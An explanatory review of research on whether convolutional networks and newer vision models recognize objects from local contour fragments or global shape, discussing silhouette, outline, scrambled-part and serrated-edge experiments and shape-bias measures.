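# Do convolutional networks recognize objects from local contour fragments or from global shape?

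## What local contour and global shape mean, and how tests separate them

A convolutional neural network is a program that identifies what an image shows by applying the same small filters across the whole image and combining their responses over several layers. These networks came to dominate image recognition after 2012. That year, a network named AlexNet won the yearly ImageNet contest with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*).

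A common explanation of convolutional networks' success at recognizing objects is that early layers detect edges, middle layers assemble the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and late layers assemble the parts into a car. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, call this the shape hypothesis. The last step is doubtful because a network could also recognize a car from the presence of wheels and windows, regardless of where they are in the picture. Psychologists and computer scientists have spent years trying to find out which description is more accurate.

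### From pixels to a label

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and the contest's training set held 1.2 million of them in 1,000 classes. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit's output counts in the next layer, until the correct class tends to get a high probability. It scores the network only on the label, regardless of whether the network used colour, background, texture or outline to produce it.

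A filter is a small grid of weights, often three pixels by three. At each position in the image, the network multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the products. If the left column of weights is positive and the right column negative, the sum is large at vertical edges where the left side is bright and the right side dark. The sums form a map, and the network sets its negative values to zero. The next layer applies its own filters to many such maps at once, so it can respond to combinations, such as two edges that meet in a corner.

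A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can influence it. With three-by-three filters, the receptive field is three pixels across in the first layer, five in the second, and seven in the third. Pooling makes it grow faster by replacing each small block of a map with the block's largest or average value. This shrinks the map, so the next filter spans more of the image. In ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, the receptive fields of the last units cover the whole image.

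The last convolutional layer outputs a stack of small maps, one for each filter. ResNet-50 averages each map over all its positions, then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these averages. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. The older AlexNet and VGG networks keep a coarse grid of positions instead of averaging over all of them, and give each position its own weights before computing the class scores.

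Top-one accuracy is the share of images for which the network's most probable class is correct. Top-five accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five most probable. Geirhos and colleagues report that ResNet-50 has a top-one accuracy of 76.1% and a top-five accuracy of 92.9% on ImageNet. The difference matters for unusual test images, because under the top-five measure a network that ranks "hatchet" first and "hammer" fifth for a picture of a hammer is still counted as correct.

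### Fragments, arrangement and surface

A local contour fragment is a short stretch of edge with its orientation, curvature or corners, described without reference to its place in the object. Global shape, or configuration, is the arrangement of all of an object's parts and contours relative to one another. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, give the claw of a hammer as an example of a local feature. To register it, a network needs only a few orientations close together and in a certain relation. Even a fragment therefore has some internal arrangement. It differs from global shape in scale, and where to draw the line in pixels is partly a matter of choice.

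Surface texture is different from both local contour and global shape. Geirhos and colleagues define it as an image region with the same statistics throughout, so a picture filled with bottles side by side is a texture, even though a single bottle is an object with a shape. Textures also contain edges, and a zebra's stripes can activate an edge filter as strongly as the outline of its leg. Evidence that a network does not use global shape therefore does not show whether it relies on texture, contour fragments or a mixture of the two.

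The interest in arrangement comes from research on human vision. Attneave (1954), in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, argued that most of the information in an outline is where its direction changes fastest. He had 80 people represent each of 16 shapes with ten dots, and they put most of the dots at the bends. He also took 38 points of greatest curvature from the contours of a sleeping cat and joined them with straight lines. The result still looks like a cat, although it preserves mainly the relative positions of the points. This is only suggestive evidence about global shape, because it is a single demonstration drawing and its corners preserve some of the original's local bends.

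Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, gave the arrangement of parts a formal role. In his theory, the visual system divides an object at its deep concavities and matches each piece to one of at most 36 simple volumes, such as blocks, cylinders and cones. An arc attached to the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and the same arc attached to the top makes a pail. The theory needs these relations, but the article is mostly about the components. Colour and texture usually play a secondary part. Biederman (2001) describes a continuing dispute with accounts in which the viewer matches the image to stored templates of particular views. Templates also fix the positions of the parts, so moving them should impair recognition on either account.

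### A hammer in three fragments

An invented example shows how a network can do without arrangement. Suppose that it has three late filters, one for a claw, one for the flat striking face and one for the long parallel edges of a handle. Each gives 1 at the position of its fragment and 0 elsewhere. Let C, F and H be the sums of the three maps over all positions, and let the score for "hammer" be

score = 3C + F + 2H

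An intact hammer gives C = F = H = 1 and a score of 6. If we cut up the hammer, put the claw at the foot of the handle and move the face to a corner, the ones appear at different positions in the maps, but their sums don't change and the score is still 6. If the closest rival, "hatchet", scores 5 on both images, softmax over the two classes gives "hammer" a probability of 73% for each. Averaging instead of summing would still give the two images equal scores, since it only divides by the number of positions. An image of three loose claws would score 9, more than the intact hammer.

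In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) limited the receptive fields of ResNet-50 to 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The resulting networks, called BagNets, compute the evidence for each class in every small patch and average it over the image. Brendel and Bethge point out that in such a model, five unconnected wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would. With 33-pixel patches, BagNets still reached 87.6% top-five accuracy on ImageNet. A classifier can therefore label most of ImageNet without any information about how the patches fit together.

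To make the hammer score depend on arrangement, add a fourth unit with a receptive field large enough for the claw and the handle together. At each position it takes the claw response just to the left and the handle response just below, adds them, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero. Call the sum of its responses over the image R. In the intact hammer there is one position where both parts are in place, so R = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In the rearranged hammer the unit finds at most one part at a time, and R = 0. With

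score = 3C + F + 2H + 3R

the intact hammer scores 9 and the rearranged one 6. Against a hatchet at 5, the probability of "hammer" falls from 98% to 73%.

The label stays the same, however, because 6 is still higher than the hatchet's 5. If the hatchet had scored 7, the network would have labeled the intact hammer correctly but called the rearranged one a hatchet. A network can depend partly on arrangement and still name a scrambled object correctly, which is a reason to look at probabilities as well as labels.

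### Why a large receptive field is not enough

Without the subtraction and the cut-off at zero, the fourth unit's receptive field is just as large, but its responses summed over the image come to C + H (ignoring the borders), which is 2 for both the intact and the rearranged hammer. Arrangement affects the score only if training produces weights and thresholds that make the claw and the handle count for more in the right places than they do apart. When a claw alone is enough to tell hammers from the other 999 classes, training does little to favor such weights and thresholds.

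Brendel and Bethge looked for such interactions between image parts in ordinary networks. They masked patches of an image one at a time, added up the changes in the class score, and compared the sum with the change from masking all the patches at once. The two values are equal if the network only adds up local evidence. VGG-16, a 16-layer network, showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, even though units in its late layers have far larger receptive fields. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more, so the finding does not apply to convolutional networks in general.

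The same caution applies to vision transformers, a newer type of network that cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other through a mechanism called attention. Distant parts of the image can interact from the first layer, but whether they do depends on the weights learned in training.

### What shape bias measures

Shape bias, the best-known measure in this field, compares reliance on shape with reliance on texture, rather than local contour with global shape. Geirhos and colleagues gave objects of one class the texture of another, for instance a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers and 22.1% of ResNet-50's matched the shape. A high percentage does not show that a network uses global shape, because contour fragments can also produce "shape" answers. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues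 (2025) point out in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that the percentage also rises when a network merely gets worse at recognizing texture.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that gets the shape right in 8% of blended images and the texture right in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that gets 80% and 20% right. They also found that shape accuracy on these images correlated mainly with accuracy on edge drawings, and not with accuracy on silhouettes, which show objects as one uniformly filled region. According to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), the textures also contain local contours and pieces of silhouettes, so a network that gives the "texture" answer may be partly responding to contour.

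### The logic of the paired test

A more direct approach is to measure configural sensitivity, the degree to which recognition changes when the arrangement of parts changes and the parts do not. This takes two manipulations. One destroys the arrangement and keeps the fragments; the other alters the fragments and keeps the arrangement. Baker and colleagues built such a pair from silhouettes, with rearranged parts in one set and a sawtooth along the edge in the other, to test their local contour feature hypothesis, on which networks rely on local contour where people rely on global shape. What to expect depends on the basis of recognition:

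| Basis of recognition | Parts moved, fragments kept | Fragments altered, arrangement kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments alone | Succeeds | Fails |
| Arrangement alone | Fails | Succeeds |
| Both needed | Fails | Fails |
| Either sufficient | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Neither manipulation is enough by itself. If a network still recognizes objects with their parts moved, it does not need the arrangement, but it might be able to use it when the fragments are missing. If it fails on altered fragments, the cause may be unfamiliar images, since Geirhos and colleagues warn that networks cope badly with pictures whose statistics differ greatly from those of the training photographs. Human observers provide a check on the stimuli. People should struggle with the rearranged objects and have no trouble with the altered edges. If they don't, the manipulation probably did not isolate what it was meant to.

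No manipulation perfectly separates local contour from global shape. Cutting an object into parts removes the contours at the joins and creates new corners at the cuts. A sawtooth outline adds new fragments, which may count as evidence for another class.

### Use, representation and learning

The paired test shows what a network's decision depends on by changing the image and checking whether the label or its probability changes. But a network can represent shape without using it in the decision. In the hammer example, if the weight of R is set to zero, the fourth unit still responds to the intact hammer and not to the rearranged one, but the score no longer reflects the difference. Baker and colleagues call this the latency problem, because a network may contain information about shape that other cues outweigh. Detecting that information requires examining the network's internal responses.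 Doshi and colleagues, for instance, compare these layer by layer to see whether two images produce similar responses because they share their pieces or because they show the same kind of object.

Tests of a trained network cannot show what it could have learned from different training. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on images with randomized textures, its shape bias rose from 22% to 81% with no change to the architecture. This shows that shape bias depends heavily on the training images, but not that the retrained network used global shape. Baker and colleagues suspected that convolutional networks could not classify by global shape alone even after training designed to teach it, but added that only experiments on untrained networks could confirm this.

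## Silhouettes and outline drawings

Filling in an object with solid black removes its colour, texture and inner detail and leaves only the bounding contour. The silhouette still contains both the fragments of that contour and their arrangement, so a correct answer cannot show which of the two a network used. It does show that the contour alone was enough, and wrong answers give some idea of what the network picked up. An outline drawing also removes the visible difference between the surface inside the contour and the surface outside it.

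### Drawings without colour or inner detail

Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, argued that convolutional networks acquire a human-like sensitivity to shape from ordinary training on photographs. Their first test used colour, greyscale and silhouette versions of 61 drawings of everyday objects. Three networks (CaffeNet, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) each gave their best guess for each picture from the 61 possible labels. Ten people per version saw each picture for a tenth of a second and then typed a name from a list of 657.

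The networks named 80 to 90% of the coloured drawings correctly, and GoogLeNet did as well as people. Baker and colleagues report that the networks' accuracy was around 70% without colour and about 40% on silhouettes. Guessing among 61 labels would give less than 2%, so the networks could clearly recognize some objects from contour alone. People also did considerably worse on silhouettes than on coloured drawings, but the networks were still about 20% worse than people. GoogLeNet tended to succeed on the silhouettes that people found easy.

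People and the networks did slightly different tasks. The networks had about a tenth as many names to choose from, which helped them because an iron is easier to recognize if "hat" is not an option. People could give a general answer, such as "bird" for a peacock, which also helped them. Kubilius and colleagues thought that people might have done even better with only 61 names.

They also found evidence of human-like shape sensitivity beyond naming. A second experiment used nine invented shapes that combined three proportions (tall, square and wide) with three characters (spiky, smooth and cube-like). People judge these shapes as similar when they share a character, whatever their proportions, and the deep networks' outputs mostly grouped them the same way. A third experiment used 22 sets of simple volumes to compare changes in properties that stay the same across viewpoints, such as whether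 an axis is straight or curved, with changes in measurements alone. People find the first kind of change more noticeable even when the physical difference is no larger, and it also produced the larger change in the networks' outputs more often than chance would predict.

These results don't establish whether the networks use local contour or global shape. Spikes and flat faces can be seen in small pieces of an object, but judging its proportions requires the whole. On the nine invented shapes, the networks agreed with people about spikes and flat faces, as we would also expect of a network that registers only fragments.

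### Borrowed textures and glass figurines

Two years later, Baker and colleagues came to a much less favourable conclusion. They first filled 40 silhouettes, half animals and half artifacts, with the texture of another object and gave them to VGG-19. The network ranked the label for the shape first for 5 images and in its top five for 8. It ranked the label for the texture first for 4 images and in its top five for 7. For most images, neither label was in the top five. For example, the network's top choices for an airplane with an otter's fur were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook".

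Geirhos and colleagues ran a similar control with 32 human observers and four networks, using silhouettes with textures pasted inside. The networks were less biased towards texture on these images than on the blended images used to calculate the usual shape-bias figures. Geirhos and colleagues considered the silhouette results much harder to interpret, because a textured silhouette doesn't cleanly separate the shape cue from the texture cue.

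Baker and colleagues then tested VGG-19 and AlexNet on photographs of 20 glass figurines. Neither network ranked the correct label first for any of them. VGG-19 had the correct label in its top five for only two figurines, a shark and a grand piano, and AlexNet for none. Many of the wrong answers were kitchenware such as "water jug", so the glass surface may have outweighed any shape information the networks used. VGG-19 also failed on five other glass pianos, although their global shape was much the same as the first one's.

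### Filled shapes and empty outlines

Outline drawings have no misleading surface, so they should have been easier if glass was the problem. Baker and colleagues collected 40 of them, again half animals and half artifacts. People named them without trouble, according to the article, which gives no figures. The networks did no better than with glass. On black silhouettes, by contrast, they did far better:

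| Images | VGG-19: correct label in top five | AlexNet: correct label in top five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 glass figurines | 2 | 0 |
| 40 outline drawings | 2 | 1 |
| 40 black silhouettes on white | 20 | 15 |
| The same silhouettes, white on black | 7 | – |
| The same silhouettes, red on white | 9 | – |
| Outlines traced from the same silhouettes | 3 | – |

Neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet ranked the correct label first for any of the 40 outline drawings. On average, the correct label ranked 328th. If all 1,000 classes were equally likely, the correct label would have a probability of 0.1%. VGG-19 gave it a lower probability than that for 28 of the drawings, and AlexNet did for 35.

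It is less certain that the outlines conveyed no information at all. Baker and colleagues compared the probability of the correct label with the average probability of the labels for the 19 other animals or artifacts. The correct label was at or above this average for 12 of the 20 animals and 10 of the 20 artifacts. They interpreted this as chance performance, assuming that a random label would beat the average half of the time. But a network's probabilities are usually very uneven. If one label out of twenty gets 10% and the rest get almost nothing, 19 of the 20 fall below the average of the others. The true chance level is therefore probably lower than half, and 22 out of 40 may reflect some weak information about shape. The correct label's average rank also suggests this, since it was better than the rank of about 500th expected from a random order.

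VGG-19 ranked the correct label first for 12 of the black silhouettes and lower in its top five for another 8. It succeeded on three of the traced outlines. Both sets showed the same objects, so the drop from 20 to 3 can't be due to a harder selection of animals or tools.

VGG-19 recognized 13 of the 20 artifacts and 7 of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that many artifacts have a distinctive part, such as the claw of a hammer or the curve of a French horn. Animals differ more in their proportions, such as the length of the neck relative to the body. This explanation is plausible, but the result is rather weak, since with twenty objects in each group, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in nine. The swapped-texture test showed a stronger difference in the same direction, with the shape's label among the network's top five answers for 7 artifacts and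 1 animal, but it used the same 40 silhouettes and so is not independent confirmation.

### From the errors to a hypothesis

The network correctly classified half of the silhouettes, so it gets some information from contour but does not process shape as people do. Baker and colleagues examined its errors to find out why.

People immediately recognize a bear silhouette whose outline consists mostly of straight lines joining its main concavities, much like Attneave's drawing of a sleeping cat. VGG-19 gave "black bear" a probability of 0.03%, and its top five answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch". These manufactured objects share the drawing's straight edges and short curves but not its layout. A network that imperfectly matched overall shape should have confused the bear with other four-legged animals. Real bears have no straight edges, so a network that relies on local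 fragments has little reason to answer "bear".

Other errors fit the same pattern. VGG-19's first choice for a porcupine was "bald eagle", possibly because spines along an edge resemble feathers. It labelled an electric guitar "shovel", "hatchet" and "assault rifle". For the glass shark, it ranked "warplane" and "airliner" above the correct label, and fins look rather like wings if we ignore where they are attached. Such cases led Baker and colleagues to the local contour feature hypothesis, which holds that the network registers short stretches of contour but not how they fit together.

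This reasoning is weak because it comes after the fact. Almost any two objects share some short stretch of contour, so a determined reader can find a local resemblance behind most errors. AlexNet's first choice for a lion was "goose", with more than twice the probability of any other label, and it is hard to say which fragment would explain that. In their own data, Kubilius and colleagues had interpreted the label "grasshopper" for a bee as a sign that the networks did use shape, but they could not explain the label "whistle" for a lion.

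They also found that networks were largely insensitive to whether the axis of a simple volume was straight or curved. This fits poorly with explaining the bear by its straight edges, although shaded volumes and flat silhouettes may not be comparable. The errors are a good reason to propose the hypothesis, but they cannot replace the paired test with rearranged parts and serrated edges.

### Other reasons to fail on an outline

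The simplest rival explanation is that the pictures look unlike anything in the training set. The coloured silhouettes in the table are strong evidence for it. VGG-19's successes fell from 20 with black figures on white to 7 with white figures on black and 9 with red figures, although changing the colour leaves both the contour fragments and their arrangement the same. For a red cannon, the top five answers included "fire engine". Baker and colleagues point out that photographs taken against the light contain dark figures much like black silhouettes, so the training set may have included some.

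Results from networks trained on larger datasets also support this explanation. Wichmann and Geirhos review a comparison of 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images. Networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human accuracy overall, while the type of architecture made little systematic difference. AlexNet and the VGG networks, trained on ImageNet alone, are well below human accuracy on altered images in general, so some of their trouble with outlines may be due to this broader weakness.

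Unfamiliarity can't fully explain the results, though. The networks of Kubilius and colleagues recognized more than 80% of coloured drawings, which were also new to them. Accuracy probably depends on which features a new style removes.

A second explanation is that, while people see the area inside a closed line as the object and the area outside as background, a standard convolutional network has no evident step for separating the two. The fill in a silhouette partly makes up for this, since one side of every edge is black and the other white, but an outline has white on both sides, so color doesn't show which side the object is on.

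If VGG-19 does not treat the area inside an outline as the object, it may treat the line itself as the object. "Corkscrew" was in its top five answers for 15 of the 40 outlines, and other answers included "hook" and "safety pin", all thin, wire-like objects. "Envelope" was in the top five for 19, perhaps because photographs of envelopes show thin dark marks on white paper. Baker and colleagues doubt that the network always treated the line as the object, because a few objects that are not wire-like also got relatively high probabilities. Their examples are a beer bottle, a coffee mug, a tandem bicycle and a trombone. The bicycle and trombone are poor counterexamples because both consist largely of thin tubes. The bottle and mug are better ones, but the network's top answer for the mug was "sunglass", and sunglasses have a wire-like frame with a curve similar to the mug's handle.

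Baker and colleagues also rejected flatness as the reason networks do poorly on outlines. The networks did much better on silhouettes, which are equally flat, and just as badly on glass figurines, which have depth.

The outlines are also a problem for the local contour feature hypothesis itself. A traced outline keeps the orientation, curvature and corners of every fragment of the silhouette, so a network that relied only on these properties should have recognized the outlines about as often as the silhouettes. The fragments the network uses probably also include the change in brightness across the edge. Brightness changes once at the edge of a silhouette, from white to black, but twice within a few pixels across a thin line, from white to black and back. A filter tuned to a single step may respond as usual to one side of the line, but units in later layers receive a different combination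 of responses from the one they learned. Reversing the fill has a similar effect, because a filter that responds to a step from bright to dark does not respond to the opposite step.

On this account, the failure shows that VGG-19's contour features depend on what lies on either side of the edge. It provides little evidence about arrangement, which is intact in both the silhouettes and the outlines.

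### The same kind of test with human observers

Baker and colleagues based their claim that people can easily name the silhouettes and outlines in their study on pilot work. Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on the same images. They started with 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle and truck. For one test they turned the objects black, fixing by hand the holes that software had wrongly filled in. For another they ran an edge detector over the photographs, which produced images more like sketches than outlines because they included edges inside the object.

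Ten people took part in each test. They saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern meant to cut off further visual processing, and then clicked on one of the 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues mapped the 1,000 ImageNet labels used by AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 to the same categories.

People and networks both recognized almost all of the photographs, in both colour and greyscale. The networks were much less accurate than people on silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on edge images. These results are more convincing because Geirhos and colleagues had replaced every photograph that any of the four networks got wrong, so the networks failed on objects that they could identify in full colour.

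As in Baker and colleagues' tests, lines are harder than filled shapes, even though these edge images include internal detail. So missing internal lines can't be the main reason outlines are hard. Geirhos and colleagues did not treat the result as decisive, since the unfamiliar style alone might have made the networks fail. They therefore moved on to their blended images.

### Silhouettes in current models

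In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared 45 models with the original ten observers on the same silhouettes. The observers averaged 71.9%, and 34 of the models were more accurate. Thirty of the 45 were vision-language models, which take an image and a question as input and respond in words. These included versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and they had to choose from the same 16 categories as the people.

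The other 15 were encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numerical features. Athreya and Malladi computed typical features for each category from half of the silhouettes, then assigned each of the remaining 80 to the category with the closest features, rather than using the encoders' own labels. The category assigned from ResNet-50's features matched people's most common answer for 71% of these images. The figure was 74% for ConvNeXt-S, a newer convolutional network, and 66% for a vision transformer. With only 80 images, these differences are too small to rank the three.

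ResNet-50 was one of the networks that did much worse than people when Geirhos and colleagues used its labels. Its 71% agreement with people is not a measure of accuracy, but it is far above the 6% that guessing would give. Its features evidently contain a good deal of information about silhouettes that is lost when the ordinary labels are used. Part of the early failure therefore came from how the features were used, not from what they contain, or from an unfamiliar style to which the new categories were already adapted.

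The claim that most models now beat people needs qualification, because the observers saw each image for only a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, while the models had no such limits. Geirhos and colleagues also published their images years ago, so some of the newer models may have been trained on them.

Athreya and Malladi also asked whether models fail on the same silhouettes as people. Their measure is zero when a model's errors are independent of how hard people find the images, and it averages 0.489 for pairs of people. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, 30 scored below this average. Four vision-language models reached or passed it, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Models that are highly accurate on silhouettes may therefore recognize them differently from people. Even a human-like pattern of errors would not show whether a model uses the arrangement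 of an object's parts, because a silhouette also contains all of its local contour, and a bird's beak or a bicycle's wheel may be enough to identify it. Athreya and Malladi, however, say that recognition on this task must rest on global shape.

*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the models it covers identified and matched flat shapes more accurately when the shapes were silhouettes of familiar kinds of object than when they were abstract. A model given only a verbal description of each shape did about as well as the same model given the image, or slightly worse. This suggests that the models rely on a limited set of features that are easy to put into words, and that they lose much of the exact form.

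Good results on silhouettes in 2026 do not imply good results on outlines, which Athreya and Malladi did not test. VGG-19 recognized half of the silhouettes but almost none of the outlines traced from them. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) comes closer to the test needed, with 50 people and 1,038 models tested on contour and fragmented versions of objects from 12 categories. The most direct check would repeat Baker and colleagues' comparison with current models, using the same objects as silhouettes and as outlines and having every model give its own labels. Without that comparison, the 2018 outline result is best taken as a finding about AlexNet and VGG-19.

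## Silhouettes with rearranged parts or serrated edges

VGG-19's errors on silhouettes suggested that it detects pieces of contour but ignores how they fit together. Baker and colleagues tested this in the last experiment of their 2018 article, using black silhouettes of a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. Two came from their earlier set of 40 and four were new. They chose these six because VGG-19 ranked the correct label among its top five for each.

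The experiment tested VGG-19 on two kinds of altered silhouettes. Part-scrambled silhouettes had the object's parts moved to the wrong places, which changed the overall outline but kept most of the local edges. Serrated silhouettes kept the parts in place but had a sawtooth added to the contour. If VGG-19 relies on local contour fragments alone, it should recognize the scrambled objects and fail on the serrated ones.

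Ten students saw the scrambled silhouettes and ten others saw the serrated ones. Each group saw its six altered pictures among 24 intact silhouettes of other objects and wrote down what each picture showed. They went through the pictures twice, first with one second for each and then with no time limit. VGG-19 was the only network tested in this experiment, because AlexNet had done worse in the earlier ones.

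### Opposite failures

The table gives the share of the ten observers who named each object correctly, and whether VGG-19 had the correct label in its top five.

| Object | Scrambled: people, 1 second | Scrambled: people, no limit | Scrambled: VGG-19 | Serrated: people, 1 second | Serrated: people, no limit | Serrated: VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 40% | 60% | Yes | 100% | 100% | No |
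| Hammer | 10% | 0% | Yes | 100% | 100% | No |
| Microphone | 40% | 30% | Yes | 90% | 100% | No |
| Warplane | 20% | 20% | Yes | 90% | 90% | No |
| Shirt | 20% | 30% | No | 100% | 100% | No |
| Violin | 40% | 80% | Yes | 70% | 90% | No |

VGG-19 still labeled five of the six scrambled objects correctly. It missed the shirt, giving answers that included "sweatshirt", "suit" and "bulletproof vest". Baker and colleagues had accepted "wine bottle" for a beer bottle in the outline test, and equally lenient scoring would count the shirt as correct too. VGG-19 labeled none of the serrated silhouettes correctly.

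People did the reverse. They named 96.67% of the intact silhouettes when shown them for one second and 94.8% with no time limit. The same people named only 36.67% of the scrambled objects with no time limit, and fewer in one second. The article gives the one-second accuracy for scrambled objects as 23.33% in the text and 28% in the abstract. The results for the individual objects average 28.3%, so the figure in the text is probably a slip.

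Those intact silhouettes showed other objects, so the six might have been harder to name. This is unlikely, because the second group named the same six objects from serrated silhouettes 91.67% of the time in one second and 96.67% with no time limit. The opposite results also rule out that one set of pictures contained less information about the objects, since people could still identify the serrated silhouettes and VGG-19 could still identify the scrambled ones.

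Six images is a very small sample, though. VGG-19 recognized five of the objects when they were scrambled but not when they were serrated, and it recognized the shirt in neither form. If the two changes were equally harmful to VGG-19, all five objects would differ in the same direction about one time in 16. VGG-19's true success rate on scrambled silhouettes of this kind could be anywhere between about 36% and nearly 100%.

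### Five guesses against one

The scoring favoured VGG-19, which got credit if the correct label was anywhere in its top five, while people wrote down what they thought the object was.

VGG-19 also has to divide all of its probability among 1,000 labels, which don't include "none of these" or "parts of a hammer", while people can give such answers. One observer said of the scrambled violin, "I see some pieces of a broken guitar", and all of them pointed out that the scrambled objects weren't real examples of their categories. Some of the human errors may therefore reflect a reasonable reluctance to call a jumble of parts a violin. Asking people for their five best guesses from a list would show how many of the errors have this cause.

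This probably doesn't explain everything. Only one person in ten named the scrambled hammer in one second, and nobody did with unlimited time, although the picture included its claw. Most of the improvement with unlimited time came from the violin and the camel, and by then people had also seen the pictures once already.

### The drop in probability

The probability VGG-19 gave the correct label shows how much its confidence changed, which a top-five score doesn't. On average, that probability was 2.26 times as high for an intact silhouette as for a scrambled one, and 58.73 times as high as for a serrated one. If the correct label averaged 60% on intact silhouettes, for example, it would average about 27% on scrambled ones and 1% on serrated ones.

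According to the abstract, the networks gave scrambled objects the same labels as ordinary ones. That is roughly true, but the probability of the correct label fell by more than half. A network that depends partly on arrangement could produce this result, as the invented hammer network did once it had a unit for arrangement.

The drop in probability after scrambling doesn't prove that VGG-19 uses the arrangement of parts either. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that scrambling must also have disrupted some local features. To separate the two explanations, one could make the same cuts but move the pieces only slightly apart. If the probability fell just as much, the cuts would explain the drop.

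Baker and colleagues also report that the correct label was 26.0 times more probable for scrambled silhouettes than for serrated ones, which is 58.73 divided by 2.26. This suggests that they divided one average probability by another. Such a ratio mainly reflects the objects with high probabilities. If the probability fell from 90% to 45% for one object and from 1% to 0.01% for another, the average would roughly halve, even though the second object's probability fell by 99%.

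The exponentials in softmax also magnify the difference between scrambling and serration. In the example that starts at 60%, the correct label's score relative to its rivals falls by about 1.4 with scrambling and 5.0 with serration. By this measure, serration is still much more harmful, but by a factor of three or four rather than 26.

VGG-19 still ranked the correct label better than chance when the silhouettes had serrated edges. The label's average rank was 96.3 out of 1,000, compared with about 500 for a random order. This could have little to do with global shape, because VGG-19 may rank tools and other compact objects highly for any dark figure on white, and serrated edges leave the larger bends of the contour in place.

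### What scrambling leaves intact

Scrambling moved whole parts, which are larger than the short stretches of contour in the local contour feature hypothesis. VGG-19 could recognize the hammer with its claw at the wrong end of the handle, but it may have relied on the claw's two prongs being next to each other. The experiment is therefore better evidence that VGG-19 can recognize objects without the correct arrangement of parts than that it relies on very small fragments. Cutting the same objects into smaller and smaller pieces would show at what size recognition fails.

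Baker and colleagues had to choose silhouettes that VGG-19 recognized when intact, because an error on a scrambled object means little if the network also gets the intact one wrong. But if VGG-19 mostly recognizes silhouettes with a distinctive part, this choice favours objects that it should still recognize after scrambling. Five of the six objects are manufactured, and VGG-19 had already done better on manufactured objects than on animals. It would probably have misclassified the intact silhouette of an animal that differs from others only in its proportions, and that animal would then have been left out of the scrambling test.

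Jarvers and Neumann (2023), in *Shape-selective processing in deep networks*, raise the possibility that a network uses both local and global shape in photographs, but that only some of its learned features carry over to silhouettes. If the local features carry over better, every test with silhouettes will overstate how much the network relies on local shape in photographs.

### What a sawtooth adds

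VGG-19's top five answers for the serrated silhouettes often included poodles, curly-coated retrievers and Scotch terriers. Baker and colleagues interpret this as further evidence of local processing, since a jagged edge resembles curly fur and the objects look nothing like dogs overall. The answers show that the network responds to the teeth. But they also suggest that serration added fragments the network associates with other categories, besides disrupting the object's own.

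The invented hammer network illustrates this problem. With the unit for arrangement included, the intact hammer scored 9 for "hammer" and 5 for "hatchet". If the teeth leave the "hammer" score at 9 but give "poodle" a score of 14, the probability of "hammer" drops from 98% to 0.7%, even though the network detects the arrangement as well as before.

If only one other class scored higher, "hammer" would still rank second, within the top five. But ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than a hundred dog breeds. If a fur-like edge raises most of them above "hammer", the correct label could end up near the average rank of 96 even if its own score did not fall. Nobody has shown that this happened. Comparing the correct label's score before softmax, with and without the serrated edge, would help determine whether it did.

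Unfamiliarity may also have contributed, since a serrated silhouette has an unusual edge everywhere, while a scrambled one keeps the smooth edges of an ordinary object along most of its contour. The human results can't rule this out, because people may cope better than networks with unfamiliar styles.

The size of the teeth probably matters, and finer teeth might have reduced VGG-19's accuracy less. *Local features and global shape information in object classification*, a later study of circles and squares by Baker, Lu and colleagues, found that retrained networks classified figures by their overall shape only when the elements along the contour were very small.

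Another option is to remove local detail instead of adding it. Baker, Wilder and Elder, in *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase*, treated an animal's outline as a sum of waves around its contour, with slow waves giving the general form and fast waves the fine detail. They filtered out the fast waves to varying degrees and had 68 people sort the results into nine categories. This changes the local contour gradually without adding anything that looks like fur.

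### Serrated edges in other networks

Jarvers and Neumann repeated the serration test on a much larger scale. They turned 685 photographs of single, unobstructed objects into silhouettes and replaced a band five pixels wide along each edge with smoothed black-and-white noise. They then matched the top label from each of eight networks to one of 20 broad classes, such as "bird". To estimate chance, they shuffled each network's answers among the images 10,000 times.

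AlexNet and VGG-19 beat chance on the plain silhouettes but not on the serrated ones. VGG-19's failure was therefore not limited to six pictures or to one kind of sawtooth.

Five other networks beat chance on both sets: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, a version of ResNet-50 trained partly on images with altered textures, a vision transformer, and CORnet-S, a convolutional network modelled on the primate visual system. Beating chance is a weak test, and all five did much worse on silhouettes of any kind than on photographs. Still, the complete failure on serrated edges is evidently not common to all convolutional networks.

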